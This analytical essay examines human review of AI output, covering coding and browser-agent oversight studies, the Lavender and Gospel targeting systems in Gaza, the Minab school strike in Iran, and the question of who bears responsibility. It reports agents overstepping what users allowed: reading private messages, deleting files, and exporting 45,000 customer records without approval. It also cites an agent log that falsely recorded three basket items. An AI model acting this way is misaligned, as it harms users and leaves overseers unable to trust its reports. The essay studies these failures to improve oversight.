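In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. An agency therefore can't find the reviews that missed a fault by asking reviewers how confident they are.

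In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action let through 40.3% of these oversteps. Most approved a fairly harmless call to the airport, but about a third let the assistant read private messages, and a third let it permanently delete an old work file.

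*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes work that is closer to expert analysis. In its three experiments, the human on the team detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. These shares are small, but the human could notice that a result made no physical sense, while the agents tended to find problems in code and logs.

Supervision can also work well. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites that try to trick their users, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised an agent. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, which they could do without fully understanding the action. This works on a shopping website, where stopping has few consequences, but an officer who rejected every surprising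 target nomination would soon have to justify those decisions.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Time is the most obvious constraint, and the one mentioned most in reports of how officers approved targets in Gaza. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of failure. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it. One financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records without pausing for approval, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left.

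It is harder to say how much extra time would help. Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the difference was presumably time spent on repairs. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Software designers therefore influence the outcome if they let an officer approve a name with one click but require a written page to reject it.

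Reviewers also relax when a system is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one professional told Dissanayake's team. If an agency improves its software so that errors fall from one in ten findings to one in a thousand, an analyst who reviews 50 findings a day goes from seeing five errors a day to about one a month, and she may have stopped looking by the time one appears.

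Persuasive prose makes errors harder to notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people take fluent writing, or just the inclusion of citations, as a sign of accuracy. An account of how the software worked can have the same effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checked the work of an agent that uses a web browser, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One participant who was ordering food believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the basket, although the basket held two.

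Reviewers lose skill more slowly, and the evidence for this is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues review studies suggesting that long use of automation weakens the critical thinking and pattern recognition that reviewers need. In Dissanayake's experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the exact rates are unreliable. Still, if catching errors depends on being able to do the work, an agency that stops training linguists will eventually have nobody who can catch errors such as "crates" for "sacks".

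Finally, even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time may have nothing to compare the output with. In the harder aircraft rounds, the researchers hid one of the three identifying features completely. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their test of automation bias because participants could not verify the advice by eye. The officer with forty names and scores likewise has nothing to check any of the names against.

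### When the system does better alone

If human reviewers miss many errors and add some of their own, an armed force may reasonably question whether to keep them. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that keeping a human in the loop for safety is very hard to justify when the weapon works better without one. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

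The best general evidence comes from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the human made the final decision, as at a checkpoint. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

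That average conceals a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns:

| Accuracy | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

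Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. The overall pattern has held since generative AI arrived. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for and read the studies. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 420 papers) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, from 171 comparisons).

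So the accuracy case for removing the reviewer can be right. Whether it is right for a particular system depends on how often the system errs, what share of its errors the reviewer catches, and what share of its correct findings she wrongly rejects. She improves accuracy only if:

error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct findings rejected

Take an invented reviewer who catches half of all errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct findings:

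| Per 1,000 findings | System wrong 20% of the time | System wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a reviewer | 200 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 16 | about 20 |
| Errors with a reviewer | 116 | about 30 |

If the second system matches faces, an agency that keeps this reviewer to improve accuracy gets reassurance but misidentifies or misses ten more people per thousand. If the system warns of attacks, the extra errors can kill. But the same reviewer removes 84 errors from the first system, so nobody can judge whether the reviewer improves accuracy without knowing the system's error rate under the conditions of use. An error rate from tests on tanks in a desert is a poor guide to the rate for trucks in a crowded city. For strikes and secret surveillance, the agency may never learn whether many of its findings were true, partly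 because nobody tells it when a person it secretly watched was innocent.

Davidovic accepts that the question is empirical, but she describes a way testing can mislead. Suppose operators distrust a targeting system whenever a legitimate target stands next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. If the developers remove the misleading object from the display, the operators will correctly agree with the system more often. Davidovic doubts that such operators still exercise meaningful control. Their good score also doesn't measure what they would do if the display left out a real school bus.

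A single error rate also combines mistakes that harm different people. A reviewer who can only remove names from a list cannot add an innocent person to it. Her mistakes spare people who are smuggling weapons, which may lead to deaths later, and somebody has to decide how to weigh those deaths against the lives she saves. The argument for removing human review to improve accuracy is strongest for a ship's defence against incoming missiles, where wrongly rejecting a warning can be fatal. It is much weaker for a building that has been on a target list for a month.

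Catching errors is only one purpose of human review. Reviewers may also be there to halt the programme, give reasons, refuse to take part or answer for the result. These functions still matter when a system makes few errors, because it could, for example, accurately list a government's critics. An agency that keeps reviewers for these purposes has to give them real power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

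### What improves detection

One common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that earlier experiments found this reduces over-reliance, but gives no figure for how much. Holbrook and colleagues mention a successful test of such techniques on the task of planning healthy meals. In their own experiment, participants still gave way in most disagreements after judging first. Because all of them judged first, the experiment cannot show whether doing so made them give way less often. Even if this doesn't reduce over-reliance, recording a first judgement lets an inspector see later how often reviewers abandoned a correct one.

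Another proposal is to plant known errors so that reviewers keep expecting them. Dissanayake's experiment offers weak evidence on this, though it was not designed to test it. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are very small, and over the whole experiment participants did about as well before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). If the effect is real, alertness wore off within a single task, and an agency would have to plant errors very often.

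Feedback looks more promising. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. Feedback may be the better reason to plant errors, because an agency could then tell reviewers exactly which ones they had caught or missed.

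Better displays have been disappointing so far. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their agent's report to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster (g = −0.65 for time) but were not meaningfully more accurate (g = 0.18). When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right with the new display than with the old one (g = 0.85). Measuring only speed and user satisfaction would have made the new display look like a success.

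The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, while in the 2026 one, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. One possible reason, from *Trusting the Tool*, is that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task. A citation that an analyst can open in a minute would make checking easy, unlike a fluent account of what the militia intends.

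Yan's results do not support the idea that people take each approval more seriously when asked for fewer of them. When a model handled eight routine actions itself and passed on the other ten, participants approved 46.1% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40.3% when every action needed their approval. Participants who wrote their own rules in advance did worse still. Their rate of blocking these actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of participants who were asked about each one. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask every time, and when it asked, they usually said yes.

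Different kinds of supervision may also compete for attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, found that those who watched an agent work and interrupted it when necessary reviewed its approval requests less closely. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most had no record to check for what they had missed.

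Dividing the work has somewhat better support. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison cannot establish cause. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments of this kind, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could have been due to chance. The finding fits the example of the officer who knows that the man in the photograph was in prison that week. In the bakery case, the software could find every message that mentions a delivery, and an analyst who had not seen any summary could work out what the man was delivering.

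## What happened in Gaza and Iran

Nobody has run an experiment on officers approving real air strikes. The closest evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In both wars, software helped propose targets at high speed. All the militaries involved say that people made the decisions, but the records of how they did so are secret, so much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officers and officials.

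### What the Gospel and Lavender produced

The Gospel is an Israeli military system that proposes buildings and other structures to attack. In November 2023 the military wrote on its website that the software gives an analyst a recommendation, and that the goal is a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. That is a sensible goal for a developer, but a complete match could also mean that analysts have stopped checking the recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, told the Israeli news site Ynet that his staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in a day.

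How analysts treated those recommendations is less certain. Later that November, the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, quoted an unnamed person who had worked in the military's target division. The person said that staff followed a checklist, had no time to go deeply into a target, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. The military's spokesman said Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war.

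In April 2024 Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and described Lavender, a system that proposed people as targets. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It was trained on data about known members and searched for people with similar traits, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

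The officers also said that Lavender mistakenly marked police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's, men who shared a militant's name, and, as in the mix-up over the cousin's phone, people using a phone that had once been a militant's.

### The sample and the 20 seconds

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. They found that about 90% of the people named were linked to Hamas, and the military then gave officers broad permission to use the lists. From then on, officers did not have to find out why the software had picked a man or look at the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

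If the staff checked 300 names and found 10% wrong, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 13%. At 10%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been wrongly marked. The sample does not identify them, so an officer looking at one name knows only that there is a one-in-ten chance it should not be there.

The 10% estimate also applies only to the list the staff sampled. The officers said the number of names on the list changed with the score the military required. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sample came from a list of 20,000 names. The military then lowered the required score and added 17,000 weaker matches, a quarter of them wrong. The list would contain 6,250 errors, or 17%, while everyone using it still believed the error rate was 10%.

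The staff's definition of "correct" also matters. Hamas both governed Gaza and fought from it, so a link to Hamas does not by itself make someone a fighter.

The officers used their 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women fighters, so a woman's name meant the software had made a mistake. The check might catch a good share of cases in which a militant's old phone had passed to someone else, because some of the new owners would be women. It could not catch cases in which the software had mistaken a male civil defence worker, or a man who shared a militant's name, for a militant.

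Some errors arose after the approval, so even a perfect review of the target's file would not have prevented them. Other software alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and the sources said that aircraft sometimes bombed the house after he had left.

### What the Israeli military says

The military denies much of this. In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, it said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's directives.

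In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a tool that starts with known members of a group and ranks other people by how much they resemble those members. He also said that people made the decisions. The Guardian later reported the lecture.

The claim about analysts could accurately describe the directives but not what officers did, since a military can order an independent examination and then allow only 20 seconds for it. The six officers were mostly talking about alleged junior operatives. The military had long had a slower procedure for senior commanders, so officers in different posts may honestly remember different checks.

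Their testimony is good evidence of what those six did, but weaker evidence of how common those practices were. The Guardian's story adds little confirmation because it is based on the same interviews.

According to the officers, a person was present but had no means to check, like the officer with the list of forty names. According to the military, that person had both the evidence and a duty to examine it. The approval logs could settle this if they show how long each file was open, what intelligence the officer looked at, and what score a name needed that day. The number of rejections would be especially useful, because if 10% of the names were wrong and officers turned down 1%, they missed at least nine errors in ten, whatever the directives required. The worksheets from the sample would also show whether the staff had used any evidence that Lavender had not.

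### A thousand targets in a day

The strikes on Iran began at an even faster pace. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article, O'Connor (2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, the American targeting platform, and 13,000 in the first month. The monthly figure averages about 430 a day, almost exactly the rate in the first five weeks in Gaza, although the militaries may count targets differently.

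Maven's general role is undisputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

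Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review a target. No public record gives the actual time per target, but one can calculate how much review a given standard would require.

Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours. Finishing in a day would require 63 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, or about 21 working 24 hours without a break. The Maven cell in the US Army's exercises had roughly 20 people, who would have had 480 hours between them if they all reviewed targets for the full 24 hours.

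| Total review time | 20 seconds each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, first day: 1,000 targets | 5.6 hours | 500 hours |
| Iran, first month: 13,000 targets | 72 hours | 6,500 hours |
| Lavender's list at its peak: 37,000 people | 206 hours | 18,500 hours |

However, the reviewers could have checked the targets before the war, because the United States and Israel chose when to start it and buildings do not move. At half an hour per target, ten reviewers could have checked a list of 1,000 in just over six working days.

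The Pentagon cut Central Command's team for reducing harm to civilians from ten people to one, then refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign, according to ProPublica. The team may not have been responsible for reviewing every target, so the cuts do not prove that nobody did. But a half-hour check of each target would have taken one reviewer 63 working days, which is very little of the Pentagon's manpower.

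For the later weeks, 13,000 targets in a month would have kept about 27 people busy on eight-hour shifts every day, which is still manageable. But targets found in the middle of a war have had less preparation. According to sources quoted by the news site Axios, Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". One of Abraham's sources said that in Gaza the prepared targets ran out quickly and superiors shouted for more. If hurry were the main cause of errors, the opening day in Iran should have been among the safest, because planners had been able to prepare for it.

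Half an hour is plenty of time to find out whether a building is a school, but it is not enough for every kind of target. Investigating whether the man with the bakery smuggles weapons took about twelve hours of reading. At that rate, Lavender's 37,000 people would take 444,000 hours, or almost eight weeks for 1,000 analysts working without a day off. Review time is therefore a real problem for an armed force that wants to attack thousands of named individuals, though not for one attacking fixed buildings.

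### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Staff had just begun phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. One mother said her call came at 11:08. Survivors and local media said the first missile hit between about 11:16 and 11:20, and a second soon after.

Airwars (2026), a British organisation that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. An Iranian prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that no other party to the war is known to have. Amnesty International (2026) found that the school and 12 structures in the Revolutionary Guard compound next door had taken direct hits. A Tomahawk has no pilot who could notice a playground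 and hold fire, and it normally flies to coordinates set before launch.

The school building had once been part of that compound. Satellite images examined by the American broadcaster NPR show that it was walled off between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found years of photographs of pupils on the school's website, an entry in a local business directory, and playground markings visible in satellite images. All of this was public before the war.

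The explanation for the strike comes mostly from anonymous sources. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had historically given less attention to Iran's navy, which used the compound. The Washington Post (2026) was told the same day that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

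Later reports suggest that old data was not the only problem. Sources told CNN, in a story carried by Egypt Independent, that commanders had bypassed database warnings that target intelligence was out of date, for the sake of "expediency". The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, writes that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It also describes flaws in the agency's target databases and a delay in moving from the old database to its replacement.

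If the officers who set the coordinates saw only an entry describing a naval base, old data misled them, and this was a shared-cause error. But if the entry carried a warning about its age, somebody had a reason to doubt it and went ahead anyway. Both accounts may be true of different people, because a commander could have dismissed a warning that the officer who typed in the coordinates never saw.

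Either way, a person was present and there was a way to check. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". That judgement seems fair, because an analyst who compared the entry with a recent photograph or an online map could have found the problem in minutes.

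Software could also have done this comparison. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want automated checks of target lists against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. But such checks would help only if someone acted on the results, and commanders who bypassed other warnings could bypass these too.

### What investigators have found

The US government has released very little information about the strike. President Trump said in March that Iran was responsible. On 19 May Cooper told a congressional committee that, of 39 incidents his staff had examined, only the one in Minab "correlated with a US strike". He did not say that the United States was responsible, and he referred to "the girl's school that is an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] base", although a wall had separated the school from the base for about ten years.

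Central Command's first inquiry led to a second one under a general from outside the command. Members of Congress have said that the general submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command has held it since. An unnamed official defended the delay to CNN, saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps that needed more examination.

In July the Associated Press (2026) quoted another official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of a school had been struck. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November.

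The only official public findings come from a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council. In September it concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile aimed at the base that went astray. According to the Associated Press in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The White House and State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

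The mission found that the attackers aimed at the building but had not checked thoroughly enough to learn that it was a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's description of this failure as "beyond mere negligence" and its finding of recklessness. Some headlines said that the United States had intentionally targeted a school, which is easy to misread as meaning that the attackers knew what the building was. The mission's findings are compatible with what an official told CBS News in March, that the military had not meant to hit a school. The two accounts differ on how blameworthy it was not to know, a legal question that depends on who had a duty to check.

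### Did software choose the school?

No public evidence shows that Maven identified the Iranian school as a target. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault, and that officials thought human error was more likely. Former military officers and people familiar with the campaign also told Albergotti (2026) that human error was the more likely cause, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. O'Connor summarises other press accounts in which US officials included over-reliance on AI among the causes.

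The companies have said little that would settle it. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven also reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web. If Anthropic cannot tell whether Claude was used for a particular target, only the Pentagon can say.

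The same strike could involve both human error and software error, though most of the people quoted on this question treat them as alternatives. If the Defense Intelligence Agency failed to update the entry and Maven ranked the building highly because of it, the software would have worked as designed on a false description. Automation could also have contributed to the error without Maven ever handling the school. Staff may have had a thousand targets to get through because software made a list of that length manageable, and a commander may have dismissed the warnings to keep up.

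Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed this up. He thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Minab fits this account in one respect, since the false assumption about the building seems to have lasted about a decade.

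The history of the building's database entry would answer most of the remaining questions. It should show when an analyst last reviewed the building, whether the note about the school was attached to the entry, and who saw or dismissed the warning about the entry's age. Maven's logs should show whether the building went through the platform, what rank it received, and whether anyone asked Claude about it. The general's April report, which Central Command still holds, may contain some of these answers.

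## Who answers when software did the analysis

After the strike on the school in Minab, people asked who was responsible. That question combines four others: who caused the deaths, who can explain them, who is to blame, and who can be punished or made to pay. Each answer can be a different person or organization. If a car's brakes fail, the driver causes the crash without being to blame, a mechanic may be the only person who can explain it, and an insurer pays.

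When an analyst did the work, the same person usually chose the name, knew why, could be at fault, and had a job to lose. When software does the analysis, these no longer all apply to one person, and a weak human check can hide that because someone still signs the file.

### A woman under surveillance

Suppose an analyst reads two years of a woman's messages because the software ranked her seventh out of two million people, and finds that she had only helped a baker order flour. The analyst asked the question that produced the ranking, an engineer decided which patterns count as suspicious, and an administrator set the software to display the top ten names. If the administrator had set it to five, nobody would have read her messages. All three contributed to the intrusion, though the engineer and the administrator have never heard of her.

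Finding someone who can explain the result is harder. The analyst can say why he asked about the militia's suppliers, and the engineer can say how she built the model, but neither can say why this woman scored higher than the one in eighth place. The analyst followed the rules, so the best candidate for blame is probably the official who approved the tool and should have known that it would regularly pick innocent people.

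Punishment and compensation were already unlikely, so software changes their prospects less. The sister is unlikely ever to learn that anyone read her messages. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the people suing could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. An inspector inside the government may therefore be the only person who asks about her case, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can answer the inspector's questions.

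### A man killed in an air strike

An air strike is public, so if one kills a man, his family can demand an explanation. The officer who approved the target clearly helped cause the death, because the strike needed his approval, but the only explanation he can give is the software's summary and score. A commander could once have called the analyst who had read the messages, but now there may be no analyst who has read them.

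In a chapter on military teams of people and AI, Devitt (2022) says that to be blamed, someone must know the situation, be able to intervene, and decide freely. People who lacked information escape blame unless they kept themselves uninformed. The officer with the list of forty names could intervene but did not know the situation. Whether he is to blame depends largely on whether he could have opened the files and chose not to.

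The state is the obvious party to compensate a victim's family, because a 1907 Hague treaty makes it responsible for everything members of its armed forces do in war and requires it to pay compensation for violations of the treaty's rules. In practice, the family has little power to collect. US law excludes combat damage from the claims foreign civilians can bring, although the military may choose to make a payment.

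Having an officer approve the software's analysis without seeing the evidence can be worse for accountability than having no human check. If an armed force openly removed the check, the public could question whoever made that decision, but when an officer signs without the evidence, everyone above him can point to his signature.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be blamed. People hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine on the assumption that they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its behaviour in ways that neither of them chose or can predict. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap and thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept the gap.

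Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not have predicted this, and they are even harder to blame if they had warned of the system's limits. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less fair it is to blame him. Nobody can meaningfully punish the aircraft, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armed forces should not use such weapons.

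The main reply is that people who field an unpredictable system choose to do so knowing that they cannot predict the result. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is still to blame if it bites a child, even if they could not have known which child it would bite. Devitt cites a similar legal argument that commanders keep their duty to prevent violations whatever weapons they use. They have to understand what a system can and cannot do, and restrict where and when it operates. The state also remains responsible for its armed forces, even if no individual knew enough to be at fault.

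The reply works well for Lavender, if the Israeli officers' account is right. A commander who knows that about one name in ten is wrong can expect thousands of errors on a list of 37,000. He cannot tell which names are wrong, but nobody thinks a general who shells a town is excused by not knowing whose house he will hit.

It works less well when a system fails in a way that competent testing would not have revealed. Some of these failures are accidents at first but not once they recur, as with a tenth strike caused by a misread map symbol. Devitt borrows a distinction from Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents from systemic harm to civilians, which results from an armed force's own rules and procedures even though officials may call it accidental.

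The reply answers much of Matthias's argument about blame, but it also leaves a gap in punishment. A criminal conviction requires proof of an individual's guilt, and as Devitt notes, proving that someone deliberately harmed civilians is very difficult. An engineer may have skipped a test on one dialect, an official may have bought the system in a hurry, a commander may have set too fast a pace, and an officer may have signed without reading. Each was careless, but perhaps none was careless enough to be convicted. The state can pay compensation and go on using the system.

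### Blaming the nearest person

Matthias and Sparrow wrote about machines that act on their own. A decision-support system always leaves the formal decision to a person, so there is someone to blame after a disaster, whether or not they deserve it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. In Elish's account, the operator shields the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the automation that had helped to confuse them.

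Devitt expects the same in war. Armed forces like to blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", or sometimes on soldiers who have lost their minds. Devitt adds "cooked apples", decent people whose employer has put them in a position where they cannot make good decisions. Devitt thinks society is likely to punish them while those who built and fielded the system go unpunished.

The American record suggests that nobody may take the blame at all. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misread the movements of an aid worker. The Pentagon disciplined no one. In secret work, the public usually doesn't know the operator's name, and an institution that protects its system may protect its operators too. Scapegoating seems more likely when a scandal is already public and officials need a culprit quickly.

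One way to tell a scapegoat from someone at fault is to ask what the person could have done with the information and time they had. An officer at Central Command who never saw the warning that the Minab data was old could have done little about it, but a commander who saw such a warning and dismissed it bears some of the fault.

### Measuring a person's influence

Engineers have tried to put a number on the causal question. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty about their action that remains once the system's output is known:

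responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

X is what the person does, and Y is what the system recommends. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A yes-or-no decision has an entropy of 1 if both outcomes are equally likely and 0 if the outcome is certain. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the recommendation is known.

Suppose the system recommends an attack half the time. If an officer always agrees, anyone who knows the recommendation knows what he will do, so he scores 0. If he departs from it at random 10% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is:

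0.1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.47

He still approves half of all attacks, so H(X) is 1 and his score is about 0.47.

| How the officer decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Always agrees with the system | 0 |
| Departs at random 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| Departs at random 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

The coin-tosser gets the highest possible score, so the measure captures influence rather than good judgement. Suppose the system is wrong 10% of the time, equally often in each direction. An expert who overrules it exactly when it is wrong removes every error and scores 0.47. An officer who overrules it at random 10% of the time also scores 0.47, but raises the error rate from 10% to 18%.

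The score also depends on which decisions we count. Suppose software rates two million people and nominates 37,000 of them, and an officer rejects 1% of the nominees. If we count only the nominees, the system's output is always "attack", which doesn't help predict which ones he will reject, so he scores 1. If we count all two million, the outcome depends almost entirely on whom the software nominated, so he scores about 0.01. The second figure is far more informative, but an armed force that wanted to look good could publish the first.

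In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer had people classify items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predicted scores correlated strongly with how much people actually contributed and with how responsible they felt, except when people who were bad at the task had a much better system. These people relied on the system too little and so took on more responsibility than they should have. An agency should therefore not try to maximise the score, which is more useful as a warning. A score near zero over thousands of decisions shows an inspector that approvals follow the recommendations almost exactly, but the inspector still has to find out whether the system was right or the officers had stopped checking.

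A low score does not clear an officer of blame either. An officer who agrees with everything because he never opens a file has almost no influence by this measure, and he may be to blame for having so little.

### Overseers with only one option

People's sense of responsibility also affects how they behave. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people without special expertise to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten flights that ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. In the last flight, every action led to a crash.

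Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and felt that they had caused it less and understood it less. Those with two, four or six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. The number of options did not significantly affect how much responsibility participants assigned to the developer. According to the abstract, it did not affect judgements of the AI's responsibility either, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

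The group with one option also made the best decisions, since the AI always left the correct action available in the first nine flights. Cutting the choice from six options to two did not significantly improve accuracy. In this experiment, only the restriction to one option made the drone safer, and it was also the one that made people feel less responsible for it.

The participants were playing a game with no real victims, and feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible. Still, the single-option condition resembles Palantir's example of a pilot who only has to confirm a target by releasing the missile. Like the participants, the pilot can in theory decline, but the participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of their decisions.

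An armed force might try to restore the feeling of responsibility with little effort, since two options were enough to restore it. A designer could put one plausible target next to an absurd one and let the officer choose. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, which would leave the officer feeling responsible for a decision the software had already made.

### The FBI's improper searches

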